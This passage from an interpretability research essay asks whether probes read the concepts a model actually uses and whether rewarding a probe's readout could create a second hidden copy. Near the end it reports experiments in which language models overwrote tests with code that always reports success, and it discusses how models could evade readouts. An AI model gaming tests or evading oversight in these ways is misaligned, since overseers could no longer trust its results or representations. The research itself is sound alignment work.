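The conditions for this are common inside MLPs. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so changes to the neurons' activations along at least 2,304 dimensions never reach the stream. Makelov and colleagues searched one of these MLPs for a direction that would change the model's answer in the task with Mary and John. They found one that appeared to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had shown that this MLP contributed almost nothing. The same mechanism may explain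 why researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

The illusion is less likely in the residual stream, where most probes are fitted. The team also found a direction there for the order of the names, and further experiments on the model's mechanism supported it. The MLPs could instead contain two real representations whose effects normally cancel out, but the team thinks this is unlikely to happen in so many layers.

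### Why steering along a probe's direction often works

There is also good evidence that the concepts probes can read affect a model's behaviour. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites several studies that steered models along directions found with probes. Tiwari and colleagues also analysed a probe whose direction affected behaviour, and asked which latents carried the effect.

*LEACE* provides the strongest evidence from erasure. It erased information about parts of speech from the input of every layer in turn, so that later layers could not restore it in a linearly readable form. The prediction error of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing equally many random dimensions left it at 0.69. The damage was similar or greater in six other models, so language models clearly depend on linearly readable information about parts of speech. How much they depend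 on it is less certain, because a cruder eraser raised the error in LLaMA-7B to 3.24.

Successful steering doesn't show which copy a probe reads. Many researchers steer along δ, the difference between the class averages. Palit and colleagues chose such directions for their probes because earlier work had found that they affect outputs more than the weights of a fitted classifier do. If two units are identical, δ has equal components along both, so steering changes the copy that the network uses even if the probe reads only the other one. A weak effect doesn't show which copy the probe reads either, because the steering may have changed the used copy too little.

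### A test for whether the two copies are the same

A series of measurements can show that a probe reads the copy that the network uses, though no single measurement can. For a probe that detects truth, the series could go as follows.

1. Choose a behaviour that depends on the concept, such as the model's own verdict of "True" or "False". Collect pairs of statements that differ in truth and little else, include negated ones, and set half of the pairs aside.
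2. Fit several probes with different penalties. If equally accurate probes point in clearly different directions, the data do not determine what a probe reads, and each one needs its own test.
3. Erase the concept at the probe's layer with LEACE, and check with new linear and nonlinear probes that it is gone. Remove the same number of random dimensions as a control, and confirm that the model still gives valid answers. If the verdicts don't change, the network can get the concept from somewhere else, perhaps another token. If they do change, the edit may have removed two copies at once.
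4. Rank latents or directions by their actual contribution to the readout, including how active they are, and separately by their effect on the verdict. Form equally large groups that rank high for the readout only, for the verdict only, for both, and for neither. In each group, replace the activations on a statement with those on its partner, and measure both the readout and the verdict.
5. For each swap that changes the verdict, discard the part that later layers ignore. If what remains has the same value on true and false statements in the intact model, the swap worked through a dormant route.
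6. Repeat the swaps on the statements set aside, and fit new probes in later layers to check whether the two representations come back together.

If one group changes only the probe's readout and another changes only the network's verdict, and new probes in later layers still find the two separate, the probe reads a separable copy. If the groups with any effect change both by similar amounts, the probe and the verdict depend on the same representation, or on two that the network computes from a common source. Partial overlap, as in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, means that part of the readout can change without affecting the verdict, and the size of that part must be measured for each probe.

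## Does further training reuse a concept or build another?

When a network learns a new behaviour that depends on a concept it already represents, training can either connect the existing representation to that behaviour or build another one. Reuse usually reduces the error faster, and once the error is gone, little gradient is left to build another one. A new copy becomes more likely when something stops the network from using the existing representation.

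### Two routes to the same output

A small calculation illustrates this. Suppose a strong route and a weak route both add to one output, which should equal 2. Each route multiplies its input by two equal weights in turn, so its strength sᵢ is the square of that weight. If training takes small gradient steps on half the squared error, each strength grows at the rate

2sᵢ · (2 − s₁ − s₂),

where the bracket is the remaining error. At any moment, both routes grow by the same percentage. If they start at s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0.01, the strong route therefore stays a hundred times as strong as the weak one, and they end near 1.98 and 0.02. The strong route removes the error before the weak one amounts to anything.

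| What happens to the strong route | Final strength of the weak route | Time until the output reaches 1.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Training can change it | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| It stays fixed at 1 | 1.00 | 4.6 |
| Someone deletes it | 2.00 | 2.6 |

If the strong route is fixed at 1, the weak one still grows to nearly 1, but this takes more than three times as long as when the strong route is deleted, because deletion leaves a larger error. If the strong route were fixed at 2, the weak one would not grow at all, because there would be no error. Freezing a representation therefore produces a copy only if the frozen representation leaves part of the task undone.

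Routes grow more unequally when each has more weights. With four weights per route instead of two, the growth rate is 4sᵢ^1.5 times the error, and the weak route ends at 0.0106, barely above where it started.

### How a learned feature holds back others

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for a closely related effect, in which frequent features leave too little gradient for rarer features of the same class. The usual classification loss makes this likely, because an example's gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident about it. When the network is undecided between two classes, the gradient on the logit has a magnitude of 0.5. Once the correct class leads by 5 logits, the magnitude falls to 0.007.

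*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified, linear version of a network when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples.

It also tests the idea on coloured images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. The researchers mislabelled a quarter of the images, so the digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time, while the colour predicted it 80% to 90% of the time. On test images where the link between colour and label was reversed, an ordinary network scored 23.7%. When they replaced weight decay with a penalty on large logits, the score rose to 68.4%.

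Both networks learned the colour rule, even the one trained with the penalty, since each scored 9.4% on images that showed only colour. But the penalty kept the network from becoming very confident on the basis of colour, which left enough gradient to learn shape as well. Colour and shape are different features, not two copies of one concept, so the experiment supports the two-route calculation only indirectly.

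An existing feature has a further advantage when several tasks can use it, because training on each task strengthens it. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) shows that the most widely shared paths through a network learn fastest and come to dominate, at least when the starting weights are small. A language model probably uses its representation of truth for many kinds of text, which would give that representation an advantage over a new one that serves a single task.

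*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found that, in linear networks with two routes, temporarily impairing one route early in training made the other learn more of the feature. Impairing a route late in training had a negligible effect on the final network.

One result points the other way. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, show that the strong route's victory depends on small training steps. Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the loss curves less sharply than 2/η. For routes with L weights each, the curvature at a solution is

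L Σ sᵢ^(2 − 2/L).

Dividing the work equally among H routes multiplies this by H^(2/L − 1). For two routes with four weights each, the factor is about 0.71, so a step that is too large for the one-route solution may still be small enough for the shared one. With a step of that size, the loss oscillates and strength moves from the strong route to the weak one. With two weights per route, as in the table, the factor is 1, so dividing the work has no such advantage.

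Kim and Lee saw the same change in a small nonlinear network with two routes. Large steps can therefore produce duplicates even when one route would be enough. But both routes add to the same output, so they would fail the third test for a separable copy, which requires a different behaviour to depend on each copy.

### Preference training that bypasses toxic features

The first evidence from language models came from a small one, GPT-2 Medium. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied how the model learns to avoid toxic text through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of continuations, making the preferred one more likely relative to a frozen copy of the original model.

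Before DPO training, researchers fitted a toxicity probe to the model's last layer and looked for MLP neurons whose output pointed in a similar direction. Many of these neurons made insults and swear words more likely. DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic neurons' weights hardly changed. Across the whole model, the weights before and after training had cosine similarities above 0.99.

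The neurons had become less active because their input had changed. A neuron's activation depends on k · x, where k is its incoming weights and x is the residual stream. Suppose k · x is 1 before training, and small changes in earlier layers shift x so that k · x falls to 0.1. The neuron then adds little to the output, even though its own weights haven't changed. Multiplying k by ten would restore its original effect.

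Lee and colleagues multiplied the incoming weights of seven toxic neurons in the DPO-trained model by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while perplexity stayed about the same. DPO had left the toxic features in place, and the model had learned to bypass them.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account. They set toxic neurons in the model before DPO to their average activations after DPO. Even with the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction, this reproduced only 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

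Most of the effect came from small changes in activation across all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxicity direction after training, and the rest contributed more. Some of the reduction came from neurons that point away from toxicity and became more active. DPO changed how much the model used many existing neurons but left the direction in which each one writes almost unchanged, so the correction still supports reuse.

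DPO compares the model with a frozen one and discourages large departures from the original behaviour, which may explain why the changes were so small. Lee and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results differ from those of an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which fine-tuned models on artificial tasks and found more localised changes in late layers. The models in that study also kept their original abilities and learned a "wrapper" around them.

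Reinforcement learning can also reuse a representation. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to navigate mazes. They extracted directions for rewarded and punished moves from the trained model and added them to the activations of a model that had never seen the mazes. The directions had the same effects on both models' behaviour. The researchers concluded that the directions had existed before training, and that training had rotated the model's representation of the mazes onto them.

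### What looks new in a chat model

These experiments began with features that researchers had chosen. Researchers can search more widely by fitting a crosscoder to two models instead of several layers, so that each latent has one decoder direction per model. If a latent's direction has zero length for the base model but not for the chat model, the latent seems to represent something that chat training added. Lindsey and colleagues found latents like this and suggested that they might be new concepts.

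Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated the comparison on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The original training method gave them 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most of these turned out to be features that the base model also had. The cause was the sparsity penalty,

λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖),

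which can hide a shared feature in two ways.

A crosscoder's sparsity penalty can shrink the base model's direction for a feature to zero. Suppose that, whenever a feature is active, it contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.4, the crosscoder minimises its loss by representing these contributions as 0.8 and 0. The feature then seems unique to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version.

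The crosscoder can also represent one feature with two latents, one for each model. As with layers, merging them into a shared latent doesn't lower the penalty. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions. A researcher who looked only at the chat latent would count an old feature as new.

To detect both errors, the team measured how well each suspicious latent could explain the base model's activations. They found the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fitted the activations of each model, then computed

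β(base) / β(chat).

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Running the same test separately on what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed showed which error had occurred.

They then replaced the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active across a batch of text. As in a TopK SAE, this limit discourages duplicate latents without directly shrinking weak directions to zero. Most of the latents that still looked specific to the chat model passed the test. The team saw similar results in Llama 3 chat models and in some models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

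The remaining latents were easy to interpret. Several responded to different reasons for refusing a request, and one was active when a user stated something false. Another had an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" About 40% responded mainly to the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's.

These latents also affected what the model wrote. The researchers added them to the base model's activations, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions for the first few words of a response to the chat model's own. The half of the selected latents that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct was at least as important as its latents,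 so the crosscoder missed much of what chat training had changed.

Even the corrected method can't show whether chat training built a new feature or made an old one respond to different inputs. For example, the latent for false statements by users may be a new detector of falsehood, or the model may have combined its existing representation of truth with information about who is speaking. Removing the base model's truth direction from the chat model and checking whether the latent still responds would help distinguish these possibilities.

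### Confining a topic to chosen weights

In *gradient routing*, developers choose where a network learns about a topic. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) let the network process every example as usual, but allowed selected examples to update only a chosen part of it. If training easily built duplicates, related examples that could update the whole network should have produced their own representations outside that part.

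The team trained a language model with 303 million parameters and 20 layers. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient pass through only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the word most closely aligned with this dimension was "California". The next closest included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona" and "Sacramento", although the team had not restricted the gradient for any of these words.

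The two-route calculation suggests why related words ended up in the same part of the network. Once one dimension carries a useful signal about California, training on text about Sacramento can build on that signal instead of creating a new one. But the alignment alone does not show that the rest of the network lacks the information, so researchers have to delete the chosen part to test this.

Cloud and colleagues added neurons to a small model and trained it on children's stories. They confined learning about stories with words such as "forest" and "tree" to the added neurons, then deleted those neurons after training. When they had labelled only some of these stories, this removed the topic more effectively than training a new model without the labelled stories. Much of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories must therefore have been in the deleted neurons too.

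A later study, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), used an artificial two-language dataset to measure how much information from unlabelled examples reached the other weights, and found that very little did. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extended the approach to reinforcement learning in an 8-billion-parameter model, using monitors that systematically miss some of the unwanted behaviour.

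These results are evidence that networks don't easily duplicate a concept, but they depend on keeping the labelled examples from updating the rest of the network. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) varies this condition. Its model has a small extra module for each topic, and the developer sets the probability that the topic's text also updates the main weights. Raising this probability makes the model better at the topic but leaves the knowledge less confined to the module, because the main weights learn some of it too.

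Cloud and colleagues also ran an experiment in which blocking may have produced duplicate features. They trained a network to compress images of digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. Without gradient routing, a network trained on only half the digits could also reconstruct the other half well, presumably because different digits share similar strokes. The researchers then used gradient routing to confine learning about 0–4 to one half of the 32 numbers and learning about 5–9 to the other, and they penalized total activity. A separate decoder that saw only the half for 5–9 could reconstruct those digits but not 0–4. Both halves probably had to represent similar strokes, because neither group of digits could train the other group's half.

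### Neurons that change while behaviour stays the same

Training can also move a concept to different neurons even when nothing blocks the old ones. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed 169 pieces of Python syntax, such as the "for" loop, through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B on two trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, Wilam selected the 5% of MLP neurons that responded most strongly to each piece of syntax relative to the same word in another role. The method uses two separately generated sets of prompts to estimate how much this selection varies by chance. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes it in detail.

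For 16 of these pieces of syntax, the grammar determines the next token, so Wilam could measure how well the model had learned them. The model had mostly stopped improving at these predictions after 84 billion tokens, 4% of the way through training. But the neurons selected for each of the 169 pieces kept changing until the last checkpoint, though more and more slowly.

| Tokens seen by the model | Neurons removed | Extra loss, compared with removing random neurons |
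|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Those selected at that point | 0.06 |
| 84 billion | Those selected at that point | 0.25 |
| 2 trillion | Those selected at that point | 0.40 |
| 2 trillion | Those selected at 84 billion tokens | 0.14, not clearly above zero |

The model came to depend more on the neurons selected at each point, while its behaviour stayed the same. By the end, only 14% of the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens were still in the set, and removing the old set did much less damage than removing the current one. This is evidence against the idea that training kept the old neurons as a working copy and built a new set beside them.

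Wilam found that 57% of neurons that left a set returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% of similar neurons that had also been outside the set. But the earlier set never returned as a whole. The best-supported explanation is that many combinations of neurons can perform the same function, and noise in training moves the network among them. Random movement alone explains the results less well, because it should affect common syntax less, and Wilam found no such difference.

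Neuron overlap also gave direct evidence of increasing reuse. OpenCoder has separate tokens for "for" at the start of a line and "for" after an indent. Early in training, the overlap between the neurons for these two tokens was 44% of the maximum that measurement noise would allow. By the end, it was 59%. The overlap increased for all twelve keywords with two such tokens, while most pairs of different pieces of syntax came to share fewer neurons. The model seems to have moved towards one representation for each role, though the two versions had not fully merged.

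These results come from a single training run, and the method covers MLP neurons but not the residual stream. Different neurons could write the same direction at different times, so the concept's direction may have changed less than the list of neurons did. Linear probes identified the syntax with a median accuracy above 99% at the three checkpoints where Wilam tested them. The information therefore remained readable, but a probe from one checkpoint might not work at the next.

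### When reuse is not enough

Most of this evidence favours reuse. DPO adjusted existing neurons, the maze training used an existing direction, and related topics were stored in weights that already held something useful. The exceptions arose because the training data was split or easy to split. The digits network could not train its two halves on the same images, and the bilingual models described earlier similarly formed separate representations when the language of a sentence was easy to recognise.

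A weak starting point does little to prevent a new copy if the error persists. In the two-route calculation with the strong route fixed at 1, making the weak route's starting value ten thousand times smaller, from 0.01 to 0.000001, only doubles the time it takes, from 4.6 to 9.2 units. A second representation of truth also would not have to start from nothing, because a language model already has directions that partly track truth, such as the one for plausibility.

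None of these fine-tuning experiments tested whether a model had gained a separable copy of a concept. To test this, researchers could start with a model in which they had already found a truth direction and shown that it affects the model's verdicts. They would fine-tune the model on a new task that requires judging truth, once normally and once with that direction blocked. They would then remove the block, edit the direction in both resulting models, and compare the effects on the original verdicts and the new task. If only the original verdicts changed, the new task would depend on a separate representation.

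## Could a reward on a concept's readout create a second copy?

Fine-tuning on a new task mostly reuses concepts that a network already has. But when the reward is computed from a concept's readout, training reinforces anything that raises the readout, whether or not the concept is present. This could create a second copy of the concept, with one copy used for the readout and the other for everything else. There are easier ways to raise a readout, though, and most rewards make those more likely.

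### Rewarding a system through its own concept

Most rewards depend on what a system does. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that a system that never lies gets the same reward under this approach as one that never gets caught lying. A reward that also depends on what the system is thinking could, in principle, separate the two. Byrnes's main example is human compassion. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain must somehow compute a reward from the content of a belief.

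Byrnes proposed a plan along these lines for AI in 2023 and describes it again in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). The plan is for a hypothetical AI that learns a model of the world and separately learns which plans to value. Developers would wait until the AI had learned the concept "human flourishing", find the activations that represent it, and attach a very high value to them. They would then stop or restrict further changes to the AI's values, to prevent this one from fading or any other from becoming as strong. Seth Herd's *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024) takes the same general approach, in which developers choose a network's goals from among the representations it has already learned.

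*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* presents a simplified model in which a plan's value is a linear function of the beliefs that describe it. A linear probe's readout is the same kind of calculation. Byrnes's plan sets the readout's value by hand, but developers could also train a system with a reward that rises whenever a probe for "human flourishing" has a high score. For a language model, the closest equivalent is a reward from a truth probe.

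The main reason to expect the concept to survive a reward on its readout is that the model also uses the concept to make predictions (capability entanglement). If training distorts the concept to raise the reward, those predictions get worse, and the prediction loss pushes the concept back toward its original form.

This protection has two conditions. First, training must keep testing the skills that need the concept. Byrnes's hypothetical AI would meet this condition because it never stops learning from its prediction errors. A language model in reinforcement learning may not, since developers often stop training it on ordinary text at that stage. Training then discourages distortion of the concept only if the rewarded task needs the concept, or if a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

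Second, the readout must depend on the same part of the representation as the skills do. The probe experiments showed that what a probe can read often overlaps only partly with what the network uses.

A concept can also change for reasons unrelated to the reward. Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023, partly because "human flourishing" is a loose set of associations that shifts as a system learns. A new technology might fit some of these associations but not others, and nothing in the plan determines which ones the AI would follow. People settle such cases by consulting their own sense of what is good. Byrnes thinks this makes them overestimate how well the concept would generalise in an AI without that sense.

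### Three things that can happen to the concept

Suppose a developer gives a network a fixed set of statements, half of them true, and the truth probe's readout is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The table compares the original network with three possible results of training.

| State of the network | Average readout | Readout correct | Network's verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
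| The shared concept has shifted, and every statement counts as true | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| The readout is always high, but the concept has not moved | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| A second copy supplies the readout, and the original supplies the verdicts | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

If the reward is the average readout, a network with a second copy gets no more reward than the original network did, because it still gives false statements a low score. A readout that is high for every statement gets twice as much. In practice, the model also writes the statements, so it can raise the average by making fewer false ones, which doesn't require a copy either.

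Only a reward for accuracy, such as one that compares the readout with labels, favours a second copy over a readout that is always high. Even then, the original concept already earns the full reward, so a second copy brings no benefit unless something makes the original less accurate. Suppose a developer also trains the model to write advertisements, and this is easier if the model treats the advertiser's claims as true. Two representations could then earn more reward than one, with an accurate copy for the readout and a distorted copy for the advertisements.

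In reply to the entanglement argument, Byrnes says that an accurate model can survive where the readout doesn't detect it. That doesn't require a second copy, because entanglement can protect the original concept without stopping the readout from responding to something else.

### How the readout's angle changes the cost

A small calculation shows how quickly the protection weakens when the readout and the network rely on slightly different directions. Let u be the direction that the network uses for truth and r the direction that the probe reads, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Training moves the activations by a vector d. Moving along u disturbs the network's skills, so it has a stiffness of 100, and movement in any direction has a stiffness of 1. As with a spring, the cost is half the stiffness times the squared distance:

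½(100(u · d)² + ‖d‖²).

The cheapest way to raise the readout by 1 uses only two components of d, a distance x along u and a distance y at right angles to it, in the plane that contains r. The readout then rises by

x cos θ + y sin θ = 1,

and the cost is ½(101x² + y²). At the minimum, each distance is proportional to its effect on the readout divided by its stiffness, so x is proportional to cos θ/101 and y to sin θ. Scaling both so that the readout rises by exactly 1 gives a cost of

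1 / (2(cos²θ/101 + sin²θ)).

| Angle between readout and used direction | Lowest cost | Movement along the used direction | Movement at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5° | 28.7 | 0.57 | 5.00 |
| 10° | 12.6 | 0.25 | 4.37 |
| 30° | 1.9 | 0.03 | 1.94 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |

When the two directions are 10° apart, the penalty for raising the readout is only a quarter of what it is at 0°, and about three quarters of the rise comes from movement that doesn't affect the network's skills. At 30°, almost all of the rise comes from such movement. Directions 10° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and most researchers would treat them as the same.

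Making the network depend more heavily on the concept hardly helps. Even with infinite stiffness along u, the penalty at 10° would be only 16.6, because training can avoid moving along u altogether. The readout's alignment therefore matters more than how strongly the concept is entangled with other skills. Probes are often poorly aligned because their weights also correct for correlated noise. In the earlier example with a signal S and noise N, the best probe is already 45° from the signal's direction when a = 1.

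The calculation leaves out several things:

- It describes a single shift that could be the same for every statement, so it gives the cost of a readout that is always high. A second copy would also need weights that compute which statements are true.
- It treats every direction other than u as almost free. Under superposition, other features occupy many of those directions, and a sideways movement of 4.37 could disturb them.
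- It keeps the stiffness fixed. If later layers learn to read a shifted representation, moving along u becomes cheaper too.
- It ignores how training changes activations, which it can do only through the weights. The cheapest movement may be hard to produce, or the reward may give no push towards it.

### Three ways for a readout to supply the reward

The last of these omissions depends on how the readout enters training. A developer can add the readout to the training objective and let the gradient pass through it. For each weight w, the gradient then contains

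∂(r · h)/∂w,

the effect of that weight on the readout. Training can raise the readout on a text without changing a word of it, and the gradient points towards whichever weights do this most easily. The cheap sideways movements in the table are then directly available.

In policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the readout is only a number. The update for each answer y is

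R(y) · ∂log π(y)/∂w,

where π(y) is the probability of the answer and R(y) is its reward. Unlike the gradient above, this has no term for how the weights affect the score of a given answer.

Suppose a model gives equal probability to a true answer with a readout of 0.9 and a false one with a readout of 0.2. The average update to the logit gap between them is proportional to

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.175.

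If both readouts rise by 1, their difference stays the same and so does the update. The update therefore does not reinforce a uniform rise in the readout, whereas a gradient through the probe would.

The reward can still indirectly cause the readout to stop tracking the concept. As the weights change, the readout may drift upwards on some kinds of text by accident, and the model will then write more text of that kind. Byrnes makes a related point about his own design, where the reward would reinforce a plan that evades the readout if one arose by chance, though it would not directly create one.

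A developer can instead run the finished text through a frozen copy of the model and take the readout from there. The reward then depends only on the text, so neither a loose readout nor a second copy of the concept inside the trained model can raise it. Text that the frozen copy scores wrongly still can. The disadvantage is that the reward no longer reflects what the trained model represents, including anything it has learned since the copy was made.

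Byrnes's design instead separates the two by having the reward update only the AI's values. The reward depends on the AI's beliefs, but the beliefs learn from prediction alone. Language models have no known boundary between weights for beliefs and weights for values. One commenter on the post suggests using gradient routing to confine the reward's updates to the weights for values. But it is unclear whether such weights already exist or developers would have to create them during pretraining.

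Another commenter proposes refitting the probe from labelled examples throughout training, passing the gradient through the fitting, and rewarding the probe's accuracy. A uniform shift would then not increase the reward, since the new probe would adjust to it. But this reward depends on accurate tracking, so it is the most likely of these arrangements to support a second copy if another part of training distorts the original.

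### Goodfire's test with a frozen copy

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment with such a reward. The team, at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long answers. A stronger model with web search can check each claim, but doing so throughout training is too expensive. The team therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro label a sample of Gemma's claims, and fitted probes that predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

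The system uses four probes. One finds factual claims in the text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must write a response that maintains, retracts or corrects it. The other two probes score the retractions and corrections, and their scores supply the reward.

During training, these reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model. The team multiplied each probe's score by ratings of whether the response was legible and on topic, so a high probe score alone did not guarantee a high reward. Training ran for 360 steps, with prompts drawn from about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history.

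Together, the trained model and its probes produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. This used the reward probes once more, to choose the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims, even without the probes | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
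| The model corrects or retracts individual false claims | 13 |

Only the first part is a change in how the model ordinarily writes. Much of the second part doesn't depend on the training, since inserting corrections into the original model's answers reduced false claims by about 25% through the same effect.

The change in ordinary writing does not seem to come from saying less, since the trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks mostly stayed within about a point, though MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, versus an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

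The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of the claims they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and handled the other 42% badly.

The probes still worked after training, at least in the researchers' tests. The researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 responses, first with the probes running on the frozen copy and then on the trained model. The shares of successful corrections and retractions were almost the same both times. The probes that detect false claims also ran on the trained model's activations, and about 85% of the claims they flagged were false.

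The comparison of the reward probes used a single training run. Choosing the best response depends only on how a probe ranks the 32 candidates, so if training had raised the readout equally on all of them, the choice would have been the same. The detection probes use a fixed threshold, so a large shift in their scores would probably have shown up, but the team never used those scores as a reward.

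The web summary of Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* concludes that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't support that comparison, because the reward came from a frozen copy of the model and a change in the trained model's representations could not have raised it. The readout survived training on a closely related task, but the experiment didn't test whether it would survive a reward computed from the trained model's own activations. Goodfire calls the result a first data point, and Prasad and colleagues say that more optimisation could change it.

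The experiment shows that a frozen readout can improve behaviour without a second copy. The original model already represented, to a useful degree, whether its claims were false, and training made more use of that information. Goodfire suggests that the model may check facts in layers with little connection to those that generate claims, or that earlier training had rewarded confident answers. Gemini supplied both the probes' labels and the final grades, so the two could share errors, although the team also checked examples by hand.

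### Discounting the reward for shortcuts

In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) used a readout from the model in training instead of a frozen copy. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, to solve programming problems and let them overwrite the tests that determined their reward. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. Both models learned to replace the tests with code that always reported success.

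To discourage this, the researchers computed a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences about situations unrelated to programming. One sentence in each pair exploits a measure, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the other pursues its purpose. The direction is the average difference between their activations. During training, the models made several attempts at each problem, and the researchers measured how far each attempt's activations lay along this direction. If z is an attempt's score in standard deviations above the average for that problem, the method changes the reward R of above-average attempts to either

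R − αz or R(1 − ασ(z)),

where α sets the strength of the penalty and σ is the same squeezing function that a probe uses.

The main experiments used α = 2. If an attempt overwrites the tests, earns 3.5 and has z = 1, subtracting the penalty leaves 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. Multiplying gives −1.6, which is worse than failing honestly. With α = 1, multiplying would leave 0.9, which is still better than failing honestly. This probably explains why the share of problems on which Phi-4-mini overwrote the tests fell from 84% to 25% when the researchers increased α from 1 to 2.

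The table shows how often the models overwrote the tests on new problems when they could, and how many new problems they solved when they couldn't.

| Method during training | Phi-4-mini overwrites tests | Phi-4-mini solves problem | Llama-3.2-3B overwrites tests | Llama-3.2-3B solves problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Remove the direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
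| Subtract the penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiply the reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The penalty changed the models' behaviour as well as the readout, since the researchers counted actual changes to the tests. When trained without permission to overwrite the tests, the models solved 15.2% and 6.8% of the problems, so the best version of the method recovered most of their ability.

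Removing the direction while the models wrote was much less effective. Wu and Tang think this is because the removal wasn't part of the gradient update, so training could work around the blocked direction. One way to do this could be to learn a second representation of shortcuts. But overwriting the tests may never have depended on this direction, which came from sentences about other subjects and may only correlate with the behaviour.

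The researchers also checked whether training had changed the direction. They recomputed it in models trained with and without permission to overwrite the tests, and its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99 in both cases. Neither model had trained with the penalty, so the comparison shows that ordinary reinforcement learning left the direction nearly unchanged, but not whether a reward on its readout would do the same. It also doesn't show whether the attempts that still overwrote the tests had low shortcut scores, as one would expect if the readout no longer tracked the concept.

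### Would training build a copy or find something easier?

The network has plenty of room for a second copy, since one extra feature adds almost no interference. The angle calculation also shows that even a small difference between the readout and the direction the network uses makes other directions easy to use. The network may already have something close to a copy. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* distinguishes the concept "actually a tree" from "what people would judge to be a tree". Learning the second helps a model predict human text, including the mistakes people make about convincing fakes. The model needs the first only if it helps predict something else.

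The same problem applies to "human flourishing" and to truth. In most training examples, what is true and what a well-informed person would believe are the same, so a probe could read either one, and a reward on the probe's output would not separate them. Byrnes gives another pair, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, so there is little reason to expect the intended concept to be simpler. A reward could strengthen the wrong concept in such a pair without creating a new feature.

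These neighbouring concepts differ on inputs where people are wrong, so they are not yet copies. They make it easier for a readout to track the wrong concept, but they are weaker evidence that training would produce a second accurate concept.

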